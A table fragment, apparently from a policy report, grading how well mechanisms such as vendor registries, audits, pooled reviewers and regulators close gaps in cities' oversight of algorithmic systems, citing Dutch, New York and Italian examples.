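| Nobody knows about it | None: the vendor registry lists products, not where cities use them | Plausible: vendors can have to help register a system | Evidence: 194 Dutch municipalities publish entries, but 148 do not | Evidence: New York agencies must report yearly, but the list is incomplete |
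| Nobody examines it | Plausible: members can share their experience of a product | Plausible: cities can audit every year if they can pay | Plausible: pooled reviewers can split the cost | Evidence: Dutch auditors examined systems and found unregistered ones |
| Nobody enforces the rule | None: members can ignore the templates | Plausible: a vendor that does not fix a breach is in default | None: advisers cannot impose penalties | Evidence: Italy's regulator fined Trento; New York barely enforced its hiring law |
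| The vendor controls what matters | Evidence, but weak: one vendor worked with a city on improvements; others refused to answer | Plausible for test results and audits; evidence only for terms such as price | Plausible: a shared reviewer can question a vendor for many towns | Plausible: the AI Act's duties for providers of high-risk systems begin in December 2027 |
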